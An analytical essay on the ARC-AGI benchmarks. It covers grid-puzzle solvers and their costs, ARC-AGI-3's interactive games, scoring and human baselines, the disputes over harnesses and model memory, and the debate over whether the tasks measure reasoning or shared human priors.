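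Land's system beat Poetiq's verified score without relying on such a loop. It generates up to 29 solutions independently: eight from the grids as text, ten from pictures and 11 by writing code. If the early solutions agree, it stops to save money. Otherwise, three copies of GPT-5.2 each read all the solutions, with the reasoning behind them, and choose the best two. A first choice earns two points and a second choice one, and the system submits the two grids with the most points.

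The system uses judges because the models tend to misread the hardest tasks in the same way, so the most common answer is often wrong. On the 167 public test inputs, the judges got seven more right than a majority vote would have, for 13% of the system's total cost. Land had also tried a judge that scored each solution on whether its reasoning was logical. This failed because more than one rule can fit the examples, so a perfectly logical solution can still miss the intended one.

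Land reports that repeated revision made results worse because the solutions became too similar. Some of his code solutions involved running a program and fixing it, but OpenAI's privacy setting disabled this during the official test, so the 72.9% score was achieved without it. This seems to conflict with the gains that Greenblatt and Poetiq got from revision. Perhaps revision helps when a program carries out the right idea badly, as GPT-4o's programs often did, but when the idea itself is wrong, it may be better to start again.

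Land said that the advantage of combining models would probably shrink as single models improved. In September 2026 ARC Prize listed a single model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 72.9%, the same as his system had scored.

### What a correct answer costs

After the o3 tests, ARC Prize began requiring every reported result to include its cost. It now plots scores against cost per task and leaves out systems that cost $10,000 or more to run. It does this because, according to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, true intelligence includes solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources".

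Chollet's 2019 formula, which does not count computation, only partly supports this. All of o3's 1,024 samples for a task used the same few demonstration pairs, so by the formula the larger run needed no more experience than the smaller one.

There is still a good reason to count computation. Given enough time, a blind search with a reliable way to check its answers will solve any puzzle whose solution it can express, but few people would call that learning. A limit on computation rules out such a search. A person thinking for an hour usually builds on earlier ideas, whereas if o3's samples were independent, as the word "samples" normally implies, a failed one contributed nothing to the next. The larger run's extra 11.8 points on the semi-private set look more like the result of more attempts than of better learning. But the smaller run solved three-quarters of the tasks with only six samples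 each, so this objection applies to a small part of what o3 achieved.

Money is also a poor measure of computation, because the estimated cost of the same run depends on which price is used. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, reported that the smaller run on the public tasks cost $6,677, or about $17 per task. OpenAI had not yet set a price for o3, and in March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of another model, o1-pro, which raised the estimate for the same run tenfold. In December 2025 it switched again, to the price of o3-pro. This is probably why Chollet and colleagues put the smaller semi-private run at $200 per task in May 2025, while ARC Prize's page now lists the same run at $26.

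Unreliable servers can also raise the cost. Land's system cost $19.69 per task on the public set and $38.99 on the semi-private set. He thinks the semi-private run cost more mainly because the system had to repeat failed requests. Even in the cheaper run, only 2,216 of its 14,106 requests to GPT-5.2 succeeded.

A reasoning model may use many tokens even on an easy puzzle. Chollet and colleagues describe an ARC-AGI-1 task that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens of reasoning. Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000 tokens on the same task, over 1,400 times as many.

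Despite these problems, the fall in price is too large to be explained by how costs were counted. In December 2024, o3's larger run solved 87.5% of the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks for several thousand dollars each. Nineteen months later, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 89% for two cents each, around 200,000 times cheaper. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% at $1.90 per task in the winter of 2025–26, and by July 2026 DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 61.4% at four cents per task.

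Machines now solve ARC tasks much more cheaply than people do. ARC Prize said in 2024 that it could pay a person about $5 to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task, and the leaderboard in Land's paper gives $17 per task for the people who tested ARC-AGI-2. Those figures are mostly wages, though. ARC Prize pointed out that the energy a person uses to solve a task costs only cents.

In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that engineering could close the remaining accuracy gap on the grid puzzles, but that closing the efficiency gap would take new scientific ideas. By December, four teams had passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks within the competition's tight computing limits. Researchers may have found the necessary ideas within the year, or engineering may have been enough to close the efficiency gap too.

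The cost per task includes running the finished model but not training it. A developer can therefore make correct answers cheaper by doing more of the work in advance, for example by training on millions of synthetic puzzles, as NVARC's developers did. A model trained this way may need only a short chain of thought where o3 needed a long search. It would look more efficient on ARC Prize's chart, but Chollet's formula would penalize the extra preparation.

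## When the solver must find its own examples: ARC-AGI-3

In a grid puzzle, the puzzle-maker chooses the examples, and well-chosen examples make the rule much easier to find. Chollet had wanted to let solvers experiment since 2019, and ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, allows this. The test consists of 135 small video games in which the player's actions produce the examples. Each example is a screen, an action and the screen that follows. A player who keeps repeating an action that does nothing will learn very little, however many examples this produces.

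AI models at first received a short prompt that began, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest explained only how to submit an action. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists what the player has to discover: what the actions do, what the player controls on the screen, and what counts as winning. The screen is a 64×64 grid in 16 colours. A game can offer up to five keys, an undo button and the ability to click any cell. Nothing moves between turns, so reflexes don't help.

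The designers again limited the test to core knowledge, including basic physics such as gravity, and excluded even conventions such as green for "go". They also wanted every game to be new. According to the technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, they considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined.

### Learning to play LS20

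According to the technical report, the games are meant to test whether a solver can explore, model how the game behaves, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it. LS20, one of the 25 public games, requires all four abilities. The player moves around a board carrying a symbol and has to make the symbol match a target before reaching the goal.

Someone new to the game doesn't know any of this, and has to start by pressing keys to see what changes. After learning to steer, the player discovers that touching a certain marker turns the symbol, but this doesn't explain why turning it is useful. The player has to guess the reason, and the only confirmation is that a new level begins.

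*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes some of the complications in later levels. In level 2, the player has limited energy and must refill it at stations that each work only once. In level 3, something on the board changes the symbol's colour. By level 5, the marker that rotates the symbol is moving, so the player has to time the contact.

The stations in level 2 raise the problem of underdetermination again. A player who has used one station once can't tell whether stations always restore energy or each does so only once. In a grid puzzle, the solver would have to rely on the given demonstration pairs to settle the question. Here the player can return to the station and find out, but the trip uses energy and may lead to losing the level. Playing well therefore involves judging which experiments are worth the energy and the risk.

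The designers still give players some help. They made the first level of each game an easy tutorial, and someone pressing keys at random would win LS20's first level about once in 355 tries. For later levels, they wanted random play to succeed less than once in 10,000 tries. So players can assume that somebody arranged the game so that its rules could be discovered, as they can with Bongard's pictures.

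### The score for a level

ARC-AGI-3 measures how many actions a player needs, and compares this with people who were also seeing the game for the first time. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the AI system took, then

Level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

Suppose the baseline is 20 actions and the system takes 40. Then h / a is 0.5, and the system gets 0.5², or 25%, of the credit. With 25 actions it would get 64%, and with 100 it would get 4%. Because the ratio is squared, blind trial and error earns almost no credit. ARC Prize stops a run that reaches five times the baseline, so the system can't take more than 100 actions on this level.

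Later levels count for more. Each level is weighted by its number, so the weights in a six-level game add up to 21. If the 40-action level is the third and the system matches the baseline on all the others, its score for the game is (18 + 3 × 0.25) / 21, or about 89%. A system that doesn't finish the game can't score more than the weighted share of levels it completed. The overall score is the average of the scores for all the games.

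The 1.15 in the formula limits the bonus for beating the baseline. The technical report's text caps the score for a level at 115%, although the printed formula squares the ratio after capping it and so would allow 132%. Either way, a bonus on one level can make up for a slow performance on another. If the system in the example earned 115% on the other five levels, its total would be 102%, which ARC Prize would cut to 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* is therefore wrong to say that a score of 100% means the AI matched or beat the baseline on every level.

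Counting actions comes closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence than counting solved puzzles does, because every action adds to the player's experience of the game. The score still doesn't measure priors or the amount of thinking, since a system can reason, run programs and simulate the game for as long as its budget allows without taking any actions.

### The people behind the baseline

ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games in San Francisco. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. They could try each game only once, for at most 30 minutes, and a typical successful attempt took about eight minutes. Most games had about ten players, and ARC Prize considered a game for the test only if at least two people had finished every level. Its statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore reflects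 how it selected them, as with ARC-AGI-2.

Individual players did much worse. ARC Prize's published figures for the 25 public games, which are meant to be easier than the hidden ones, add up to 145 completed games in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the game R11L finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried BP35 did.

The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's count, but found that one lucky early choice could affect the result too much. Because the median excludes people who gave up, the baseline is harder to match than the performance of the average person tested. On the last level of BP35, for example, it comes from two players who were better at the game than most.

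### From under 1% to 100%

ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games. The scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that controls what a model is shown, what it retains and what it can run during a test. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies. Another harness, the Provider Adapter, also uses the memory features that the model's developer built for it.

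| 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, the best of four models | 0.5% | Standard |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | – |
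| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% | – |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Provider Adapter |

The June score comes from *Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026). The last three scores were their companies' highest at the start of December. ARC Prize lists them without naming the harness, but Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% only with the Provider Adapter.

A score below 1% is very low even under this formula. A system that finished only the tutorial of every six-level game, and took twice as many actions as people did, would score 0.25 / 21, or 1.2%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games from the spring to find out what was going wrong. In the game CD82, the player must turn a bucket and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 knew which key turned the bucket by its fourth action, and had seen another key apply the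 paint by its sixth. It never combined the two facts into a plan and scored zero, whereas eight of 11 people finished the game.

Sometimes a model won a level with a wrong theory of its rules. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of KA59 in 37 actions while treating a click as a way to teleport its character. That level was easy enough to win this way, but the second required matching and pushing shapes, and Opus kept clicking on the targets because that had seemed to work before. Prior knowledge could also mislead the models. GPT-5.5 mistook LS20 for the arcade game Breakout and spent its actions testing Breakout's rules.

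Doing well on the grid puzzles doesn't guarantee success at the games. In ARC Prize's table, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored only slightly higher on the puzzles, 83.9%, but got 72.44% on the games. Different harnesses could account for some of the gap.

Progress was also fast in the offline competition, which uses another 55 hidden games and gives entries nine hours without an internet connection. Tufa Labs had won a trial competition in 2025 with 12.58%, using a small image network that learned which actions were likely to change the screen. In mid-2026, it led the full competition with a new entry, The Duck. According to ARC Prize, The Duck had an open-weight language model with 27 billion parameters write and run Python code as it played. The team found that giving the model hand-made tools hurt its performance.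 Tufa Labs won the competition in December with 72.56%. This is higher than GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% with the standard harness, but the two systems played different games, and the Tufa Labs entry was built for the competition.

### What a model is allowed to remember

The harness became a matter of dispute in July. OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on simple-looking games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) blames much of this on two features of ARC Prize's harness:

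- It deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see what it had done, along with some brief notes, but not the thinking behind it.
- It dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A 64×64 screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history had room for about 42 screens. After that, the model began to lose its earliest observations.

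OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from one turn to the next, and the other, called compaction, summarizes a long history instead of cutting it off. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on these games.

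The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. But Opus 5 was tested on the harder, semi-private games, so the comparison doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol is better at ARC-AGI-3.

ARC Prize used such a bare harness because it wanted to compare all models under the same conditions and worried that a more elaborate harness would contain human solutions. In an extreme case, a program that replays recorded human actions can score 100% on the public games. ARC Prize had also hired researchers to build general harnesses and showed them only three of the games. One of these harnesses raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, but on BP35 the model scored 0% with or without it. The harness supplied a strategy that suited some games, and the model couldn't find one for the others.

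OpenAI's settings were different because nobody had designed them for ARC. According to The Decoder, Chollet thought a harness containing knowledge of the benchmark was off limits, but general settings available to every customer were fair. He acknowledged that models from different companies would then run under different conditions, and thought this acceptable if ARC Prize clearly reported the settings and the cost. He seems right to allow such settings. The human testers could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, so deleting a model's reasoning after every action made the comparison with people less fair.

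From September, ARC Prize reported results for both harnesses. The standard one is for comparing models through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter is for finding out how well each performs with its developer's own memory features. These are some of GPT-6 Astra's scores on the semi-private games, with the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
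|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The amount of reasoning mattered a great deal with the standard harness but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. With the standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. Perhaps it did more of its thinking in its visible replies, which that harness keeps, when private reasoning was turned off.

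TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. It also criticizes the many news reports, including its own, that compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the harnesses were different. That criticism is fair, but the headline goes too far, because both the model and its memory made a large difference. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same kind of memory in OpenAI's July experiment and scored only 38.3%, on easier games. In the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

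The standard harness changed slightly during the year. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* mentions a new prompt that explicitly invited models to carry information forward. The new prompt could explain some of the rise in scores since March, though Opus 4.8 reached only 1.5%.

Unlike the grid puzzles, the games are still much cheaper for people to solve than for machines. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt before bonuses. At the human success rate on the public games, that is roughly $35 per finished game, including the $5 bonus.

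### Writing the rules down as a program

Zeng and colleagues went much further than OpenAI in changing the harness. Their system, Schema, has a language model write a program that predicts the next screen from the current one and the chosen action. It then works as follows:

1. The harness runs the program on every action so far and reports any wrong predictions.
2. The model revises the program until it reproduces the whole history.
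3. The harness searches inside the program for a sequence of actions that leads to a target chosen by the model. This uses no actions in the real game.
4. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time, and stops as soon as the real screen differs from the predicted one.

This is program synthesis in which the solver also chooses the examples. The target in the third step can be the end of the level or a situation in which two possible rules would lead to different screens.

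With Claude Fable 5, Schema scored 99.2% on the 25 public games, compared with 58.7% for the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It finished all the games using 57% as many actions as the human baseline. To see which parts of Schema mattered, Zeng and colleagues removed them one at a time and tested each version with the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten games that took humans the most actions.

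| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 72.9% |
| Rules written in ordinary prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No checking against the history | 62.3% |
| No search for a plan | 59.2% |
| No stopping when a prediction fails | 52.4% |

Stopping after a wrong prediction mattered most. In level 2 of LS20, the version that didn't stop had assumed that energy stations could be used again. It kept following its old plan even after receiving the example that refuted this rule. It took another 42 actions after its first wrong prediction, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy.

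ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists other custom harnesses with self-reported scores on the same public games. Several use executable models of the games, and the highest scored 100%. ARC Prize doesn't treat such scores as evidence of progress towards general intelligence, because developers can study the public games while building their harnesses. This objection applies less to Schema, which also helped with games from other benchmarks. On a set of 21 text games with hidden rules, GPT-6 Astra at medium reasoning effort won 11 with a basic harness and 19 with Schema. At maximum effort, the gain was smaller, from 19 to 21.

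In April, the technical report predicted that the best general ideas from custom harnesses would eventually become part of the models. GPT-6 Astra's results fit this prediction, since the model matched Schema's score without being given a program for testing rules or searching for plans.

### Astra's notes and its action counts

Astra's visible notes use what ARC Prize describes as a shorthand that the model invented for each game. In S5I5, a game with coloured parts that extend and retract, it wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", using numbers for the colours. Other notes recorded the positions of controls and what each one did. In WA30, it kept track of the turn, the player's position and direction, and what the player was carrying. Claude Opus 5 had already done something similar. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported in July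 that it put games into algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections.

These notes are better evidence of learning than a finished level, since Opus 4.7 finished a level of KA59 with a false idea of what a click did. In its notes, Astra separates the rules of a game from its current state and writes out several steps before taking them. The spring models failed to do this in CD82. But the notes don't show how Astra chose its experiments or how many wrong rules it considered first. Astra's best scores also came with the Provider Adapter, which preserves private reasoning that ARC Prize can't read.

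It's equally hard to see how people learn the games, because ARC Prize's recordings contain only their actions. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) partly fills this gap with recordings of people thinking aloud as they play. Researchers can now compare when a person and a model adopt a rule, and what makes each give it up.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, the test's makers had thought that AI systems might learn to finish the games but would need far more exploration than people, so action efficiency would still distinguish the two. ARC Prize now says that this is still true of brute-force methods, but that the best models either fail to understand a game or play it about as efficiently as people do.

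A low action count doesn't necessarily mean that the system learned the rules from fewer examples, because the count includes both the actions spent discovering the rules and those spent applying them. On level 5 of LS20, for example, Schema without its search for plans began with a program that correctly predicted all 252 earlier actions it was checked against, but it worked out its route by hand and took 233 actions. The full system took 65. Astra may also have beaten people partly by planning shorter routes once it knew the rules. To measure learning alone, researchers would have to record when each player first had the right rules.

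## Do the tasks measure reasoning or shared human priors?

More than one rule can fit the demonstration pairs in a grid puzzle, and the solver can't experiment to decide between them, as a player of ARC-AGI-3 can. The solver gets credit for the answer that follows from the rule the puzzle-maker had in mind, so the puzzles may reward similarity to people instead of reasoning. As Goodman's riddle suggests, a machine could reason faultlessly and still score zero because it chose a rule that no person would think of. A machine that hardly reasons could also score well because it had absorbed human habits.

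*Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (Deliège, Beger and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ARC rule could in theory be any algorithm, but researchers tacitly accept that people should be able to understand it and put it into words. The demonstration pairs don't indicate this restriction. The blog post *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* calls the format itself anthropocentric, because two-dimensional grids suit human vision, whereas a plain list is more natural for logic. The post also calls it odd that shapes in an array of numbers should affect each other by touching.

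### A second rule that fits every pair

Here is an invented puzzle in which each input is a row of three coloured cells and each output is a single cell:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | 2 4 7 | 4 |
| Second pair | 9 5 1 | 5 |
| Test | 6 3 8 | ? |

A person sees that red, yellow and orange give yellow, and that brown, grey and blue give grey, and infers that the rule is to keep the middle cell, so the answer is 3 (green). A language model usually receives the digits, and it might infer that the rule is to keep the second smallest number, since 2, 4 and 7 give 4, and 9, 5 and 1 give 5. By that rule the answer is 6 (pink). Both rules are short and fit both pairs, but the person would never consider the second one, because the picture contains no numbers.

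Models sometimes use a rule other than the intended one. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes a puzzle in which the solver should remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fitted every demonstration pair but gave the wrong grid on the test input. In another puzzle, where the solver should keep the middle colour of a row, Claude Sonnet 4 looked for the rarest numbers and took the second smallest of them, which happened to give the right grid.

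Even people who know the intended rule can extend it in different ways. In one of Chollet's published tasks, each row of a 3×3 grid has one grey cell, and the position of that cell determines the colour of the whole row in the output. Researchers on two projects wrote programs to generate more examples of the task. One project kept to 3×3 grids, while the other allowed wider grids, divided each into three regions, and coloured each row according to the region that held its odd cell. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, note that both versions agree with Chollet's pairs, but a solver would have little reason to guess the wider one. They asked models to write programs for the rules of 400 such tasks, and only about 3% of the programs passed when tested on the second project's broader examples. An ARC puzzle is fair only if the test input stays close to the demonstration pairs, and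 how close it must be is also a matter of human judgement.

### The dispute over core knowledge

Chollet tried to limit the role of convention by restricting the tasks to core knowledge, which he considered innate. Psychologists disagree about how much of that knowledge is innate. In 1992 Karen Wynn showed five-month-old babies a doll, hid it behind a screen, and added a second doll as they watched. When the screen dropped, they looked longer if there was only one doll. When she began with two dolls and took one away, they looked longer if there were still two. Wynn concluded that babies can add and subtract small numbers, and that wrong totals surprise them.

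Ten years later Leslie Cohen and Kathryn Marks pointed out that in both cases the babies had looked longer at the number of dolls they saw at the start. The babies may just have preferred a familiar sight. Familiarity doesn't explain another of Wynn's results, in which babies who saw one doll added to another looked longer at three dolls than at two. Cohen and Marks suggested that babies also look longer when there is more to look at. So psychologists studying core knowledge, like someone solving an ARC task, have to choose between two rules that fit the same few observations.

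There is a similar argument about objects. Four-month-olds seem to see a rod moving behind a box as one connected thing, but newborns in similar experiments did not. Newborns may see too poorly to show what they know, or babies may learn to see objects this way by watching things move. Chollet listed this uncertainty among the weaknesses of his test, but considered the theory of core knowledge credible enough to use.

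For ARC, whether all test-takers have this knowledge matters more than whether they were born with it. Chollet's formula treats innate and learned knowledge alike. But if people learn about objects from years of looking at the world, an adult who solves a puzzle from three example pairs has had a lot of relevant training. Comparing that person with a machine as though the person had seen only three examples would be misleading.

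Chollet also said that a test should describe its priors exhaustively, but his list of four kinds is incomplete. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) call the knowledge that ARC requires "enormously open-ended", since even recognizing an object can depend on the context. Beger, Yi and colleagues add another prior, the assumption that a simple combination of core ideas is better than a complicated one. People also assume that the puzzle-maker chose the examples to be helpful.

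Chollet could answer that these are ways of learning rather than knowledge. His paper distinguishes knowledge about the world, which a test should control for, from what he calls meta-learning priors, which govern how people learn. One such prior is the assumption that the world consists of parts made of smaller parts. He thinks a test shouldn't control for meta-learning priors, because they are the intelligence the test is meant to measure. Much of the disagreement about ARC depends on whether the preference for natural rules is a good way of learning, which the test should reward, or knowledge of what human puzzle-makers like, which it should control for. Chollet admitted that the boundary between the two is subjective.

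It's also unclear that machines can have the same priors as people. Chollet wrote that systems with fewer priors would be at a disadvantage, and that nobody should use such a test on systems with more. Taken literally, the second condition rules out every large language model, because these models learn from human writing, which contains far more than core knowledge. Networks trained only on ARC have too few priors. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* reports that a basic image network solved about 27% of the public evaluation tasks. Building in assumptions about pictures, such as that position has two dimensions and that moving or enlarging a drawing doesn't change what it shows, raised the score to 54.5%. Roughly half of that score therefore depended on priors that any sighted person brings to the puzzles.

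### Seeing the grid

A picture on a screen lets people use these priors with almost no effort, but text does not. When a grid 20 cells wide is written out row by row, neighboring cells in a horizontal line stay next to each other, while those in a vertical line end up 20 places apart. To test how much this matters, Xu, Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 simple puzzles in two orientations, with 50 of each kind, in *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2023). They then replaced the text grids with lists of the objects in each grid.

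| Puzzle | Text grid, horizontal | Text grid, vertical | List of objects, horizontal | List of objects, vertical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill a shape | 46 | 1 | 48 | 49 |
| Move a shape | 12 | 0 | 21 | 20 |
| Pile up shapes | 32 | 0 | 42 | 37 |

GPT-4 could work out how to fill a shape, but it solved almost none of the same puzzles when they were rotated to run vertically. Its failures on the vertical versions are therefore weak evidence about its ability to infer rules.

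On 50 real ARC tasks, chosen because they were easy for the search program ARGA, lists of objects raised the number GPT-4 solved from 13 to 23. The share of right answers with correct reasoning rose even more, from three of 13 with text grids to 20 of 23 with the lists. But ARGA also produced the lists, dividing each grid in the way that best suited its own solution, so the lists may have revealed part of the rule. Across all 400 training tasks, the gain was proportionally much smaller, from 81 to 97.

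Showing the tasks as pictures didn't help the models of that period. Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, found that GPT-4V, which could take images, did substantially worse than the text-only GPT-4. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4V their 50 tasks as pictures, and it solved two.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tried to separate perception from reasoning. They had a model describe each picture separately, so that it couldn't compare examples, and then gave it the descriptions along with the puzzle. They used three sets of puzzles that resemble ARC. With the descriptions, GPT-4o's score rose from 8% to 20% on Mini-ARC, which has 5×5 grids, and from 62% to 73% on a set of Bongard-style problems. In the third set, the solver has to work out which objects make a light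 come on. A weaker model, LLaVA-1.5, scored 22% on these puzzles from the pictures, 34.5% with its own descriptions, and 82.5% with descriptions by GPT-4o, which scored 93% by itself. The researchers also read through the models' failures on the original picture puzzles and traced more than 80% of them to misperception.

That percentage probably exaggerates the problem, because they classified each failure by its earliest mistake. A model that misreads a grid may also be unable to find the rule, but this method counts only the misreading. In a sample of 50 Mini-ARC puzzles, the descriptions reduced perception failures from 39 to 24, while reasoning failures rose from 5 to 13. Even with the descriptions, GPT-4o failed four-fifths of the full set.

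The instructions for the descriptions also told the model to look for the features that people notice, so the model received human priors as well as better perception. Probably no one could supply one without the other, because deciding which cells belong together is already a step towards finding the rule, as it was for the programs that solved Raven's matrices from typed descriptions.

### Asking models for their rules

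ConceptARC, a set of puzzles that Moskvichev and colleagues published in 2023, makes it easier to tell whether a solver understands the intended concept. A solver that does should be able to use the concept in several different puzzles. The set covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", with ten tasks for each and three test inputs per task. Most of the tasks are easy for people. GPT-4 did much worse than people, and worse than the best search program for ARC.

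By 2025, OpenAI's o3 had overtaken people on the 480 test inputs, getting 77% right compared with their 73%. Beger and colleagues asked three models to draw the output and state the rule they had used, then compared these rules with the ones the designers had intended. They called a rule unintended if it fitted every demonstration pair but differed from the designers' rule. The table gives the results when the models could also run Python code.

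| Solver | Right grids | Right grids with an unintended or wrong rule | Wrong grids with the intended rule | Wrong grids with an unintended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 76% | 27% | 9% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60% | 28% | 6% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55% | 19% | 30% | 21% |
| o3, images | 29% | 30% | 28% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 6% | 21% | 20% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 7% | 39% | 11% | 3% |
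| People, images | 73% | 7% | – | – |

The last three columns give shares of the right or wrong grids, not of all answers. The human figure is less certain than the others because the rules for about a fifth of people's right answers were missing or too vague to classify, and the original study didn't collect rules for wrong answers.

The last column supports the objection best. More than half of o3's wrong answers to the text puzzles came with a rule that fitted every demonstration pair. Across all its answers, o3 found a rule that fitted the pairs for about 86% of the test inputs, but it found the intended rule for only about 57%. It drew the right grid 96% of the time when it had the intended rule and about 55% of the time when it had an unintended one. A large part of o3's score therefore depended on whether it chose the designers' rule from among those that fitted.

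Some of o3's unintended rules were reasonable for a solver that sees only digits. In one puzzle, one colour had to replace another. The replacing colour happened to have the higher number in both demonstrations, and o3 used the numbers to decide which colour should replace the other. People might do the same if they saw digits instead of colours, but Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this.

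Other rules were bad by almost any standard. For a puzzle about completing a shape, o3 gave what amounted to a separate rule for each demonstration. It wrote a five-step procedure for trimming rows and measuring how often they repeat, just to extract one copy of a repeating pattern. A learner that preferred short rules would avoid these in most languages, so the problem here is poor induction, not an unfamiliar vocabulary.

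With images, the scores instead greatly understated how often Gemini understood the puzzle. It stated the intended rule for 23.5% of the inputs but drew the right grid for only 5.8%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid.

Beger and colleagues also tried replacing the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "&". This changes none of the intended rules, so a solver that relied only on core knowledge should do equally well. GPT-5.2's score fell from about 79% to 65% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and from about 23% to 15% on those of ARC-AGI-2. Part of its score therefore depended on a notation that the puzzle-makers consider arbitrary. Beger and colleagues suspect that the model had adapted to the digits through training on ARC tasks.

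### More examples and more test inputs

A single test input can't always distinguish the intended rule from a wrong one that happens to give the right answer. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts, each with three demonstration pairs and ten test inputs. They checked every puzzle by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous. The best model they tested, the open-weight Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the test inputs right. It solved at least one input in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

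If its chance of success had been an independent 63% on every input, it would have solved all ten in only about 1% of the puzzles. So it seems to have learned some of the rules. In many other puzzles, it used a rule that worked on only some inputs, or made mistakes applying the right rule.

Mondorf and colleagues also trained the image network from *ARC Is a Vision Problem* on the new puzzles. With three pairs per puzzle, it got 18% of the test inputs right. With 24 pairs it got 77%, and it solved all ten inputs in 58% of the puzzles, far more than any reasoning model had managed from three pairs. The rules and the network's design were the same both times. With three pairs, the network lacked enough evidence to choose between the rules, and people make up for that lack with their priors. This is what the objection would predict, but learning from three pairs what another system learns from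 24 is also very close to what Chollet means by intelligence.

Other failures don't come from unusual priors. *PotARCin* tested five models from early 2026 on Chollet's training tasks. Besides writing a program for each rule, the models had to judge whether new pairs followed it, make up a pair of their own, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. When a model had written a correct program but made a mistake in another exercise, its answer agreed with its program only 21% of the time. Such a model has found the human rule but failed to apply it. Most of the models ran at low reasoning effort, though, so they might be more consistent with more time to think.

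### The case for using human priors

Defenders of ARC can accept most of this evidence. No learner can generalize without priors, so no test of generalization can avoid requiring them. Chollet regards human priors as the source of people's ability to learn quickly, not as a contamination of it. A test built on other priors would favour whichever machines shared them.

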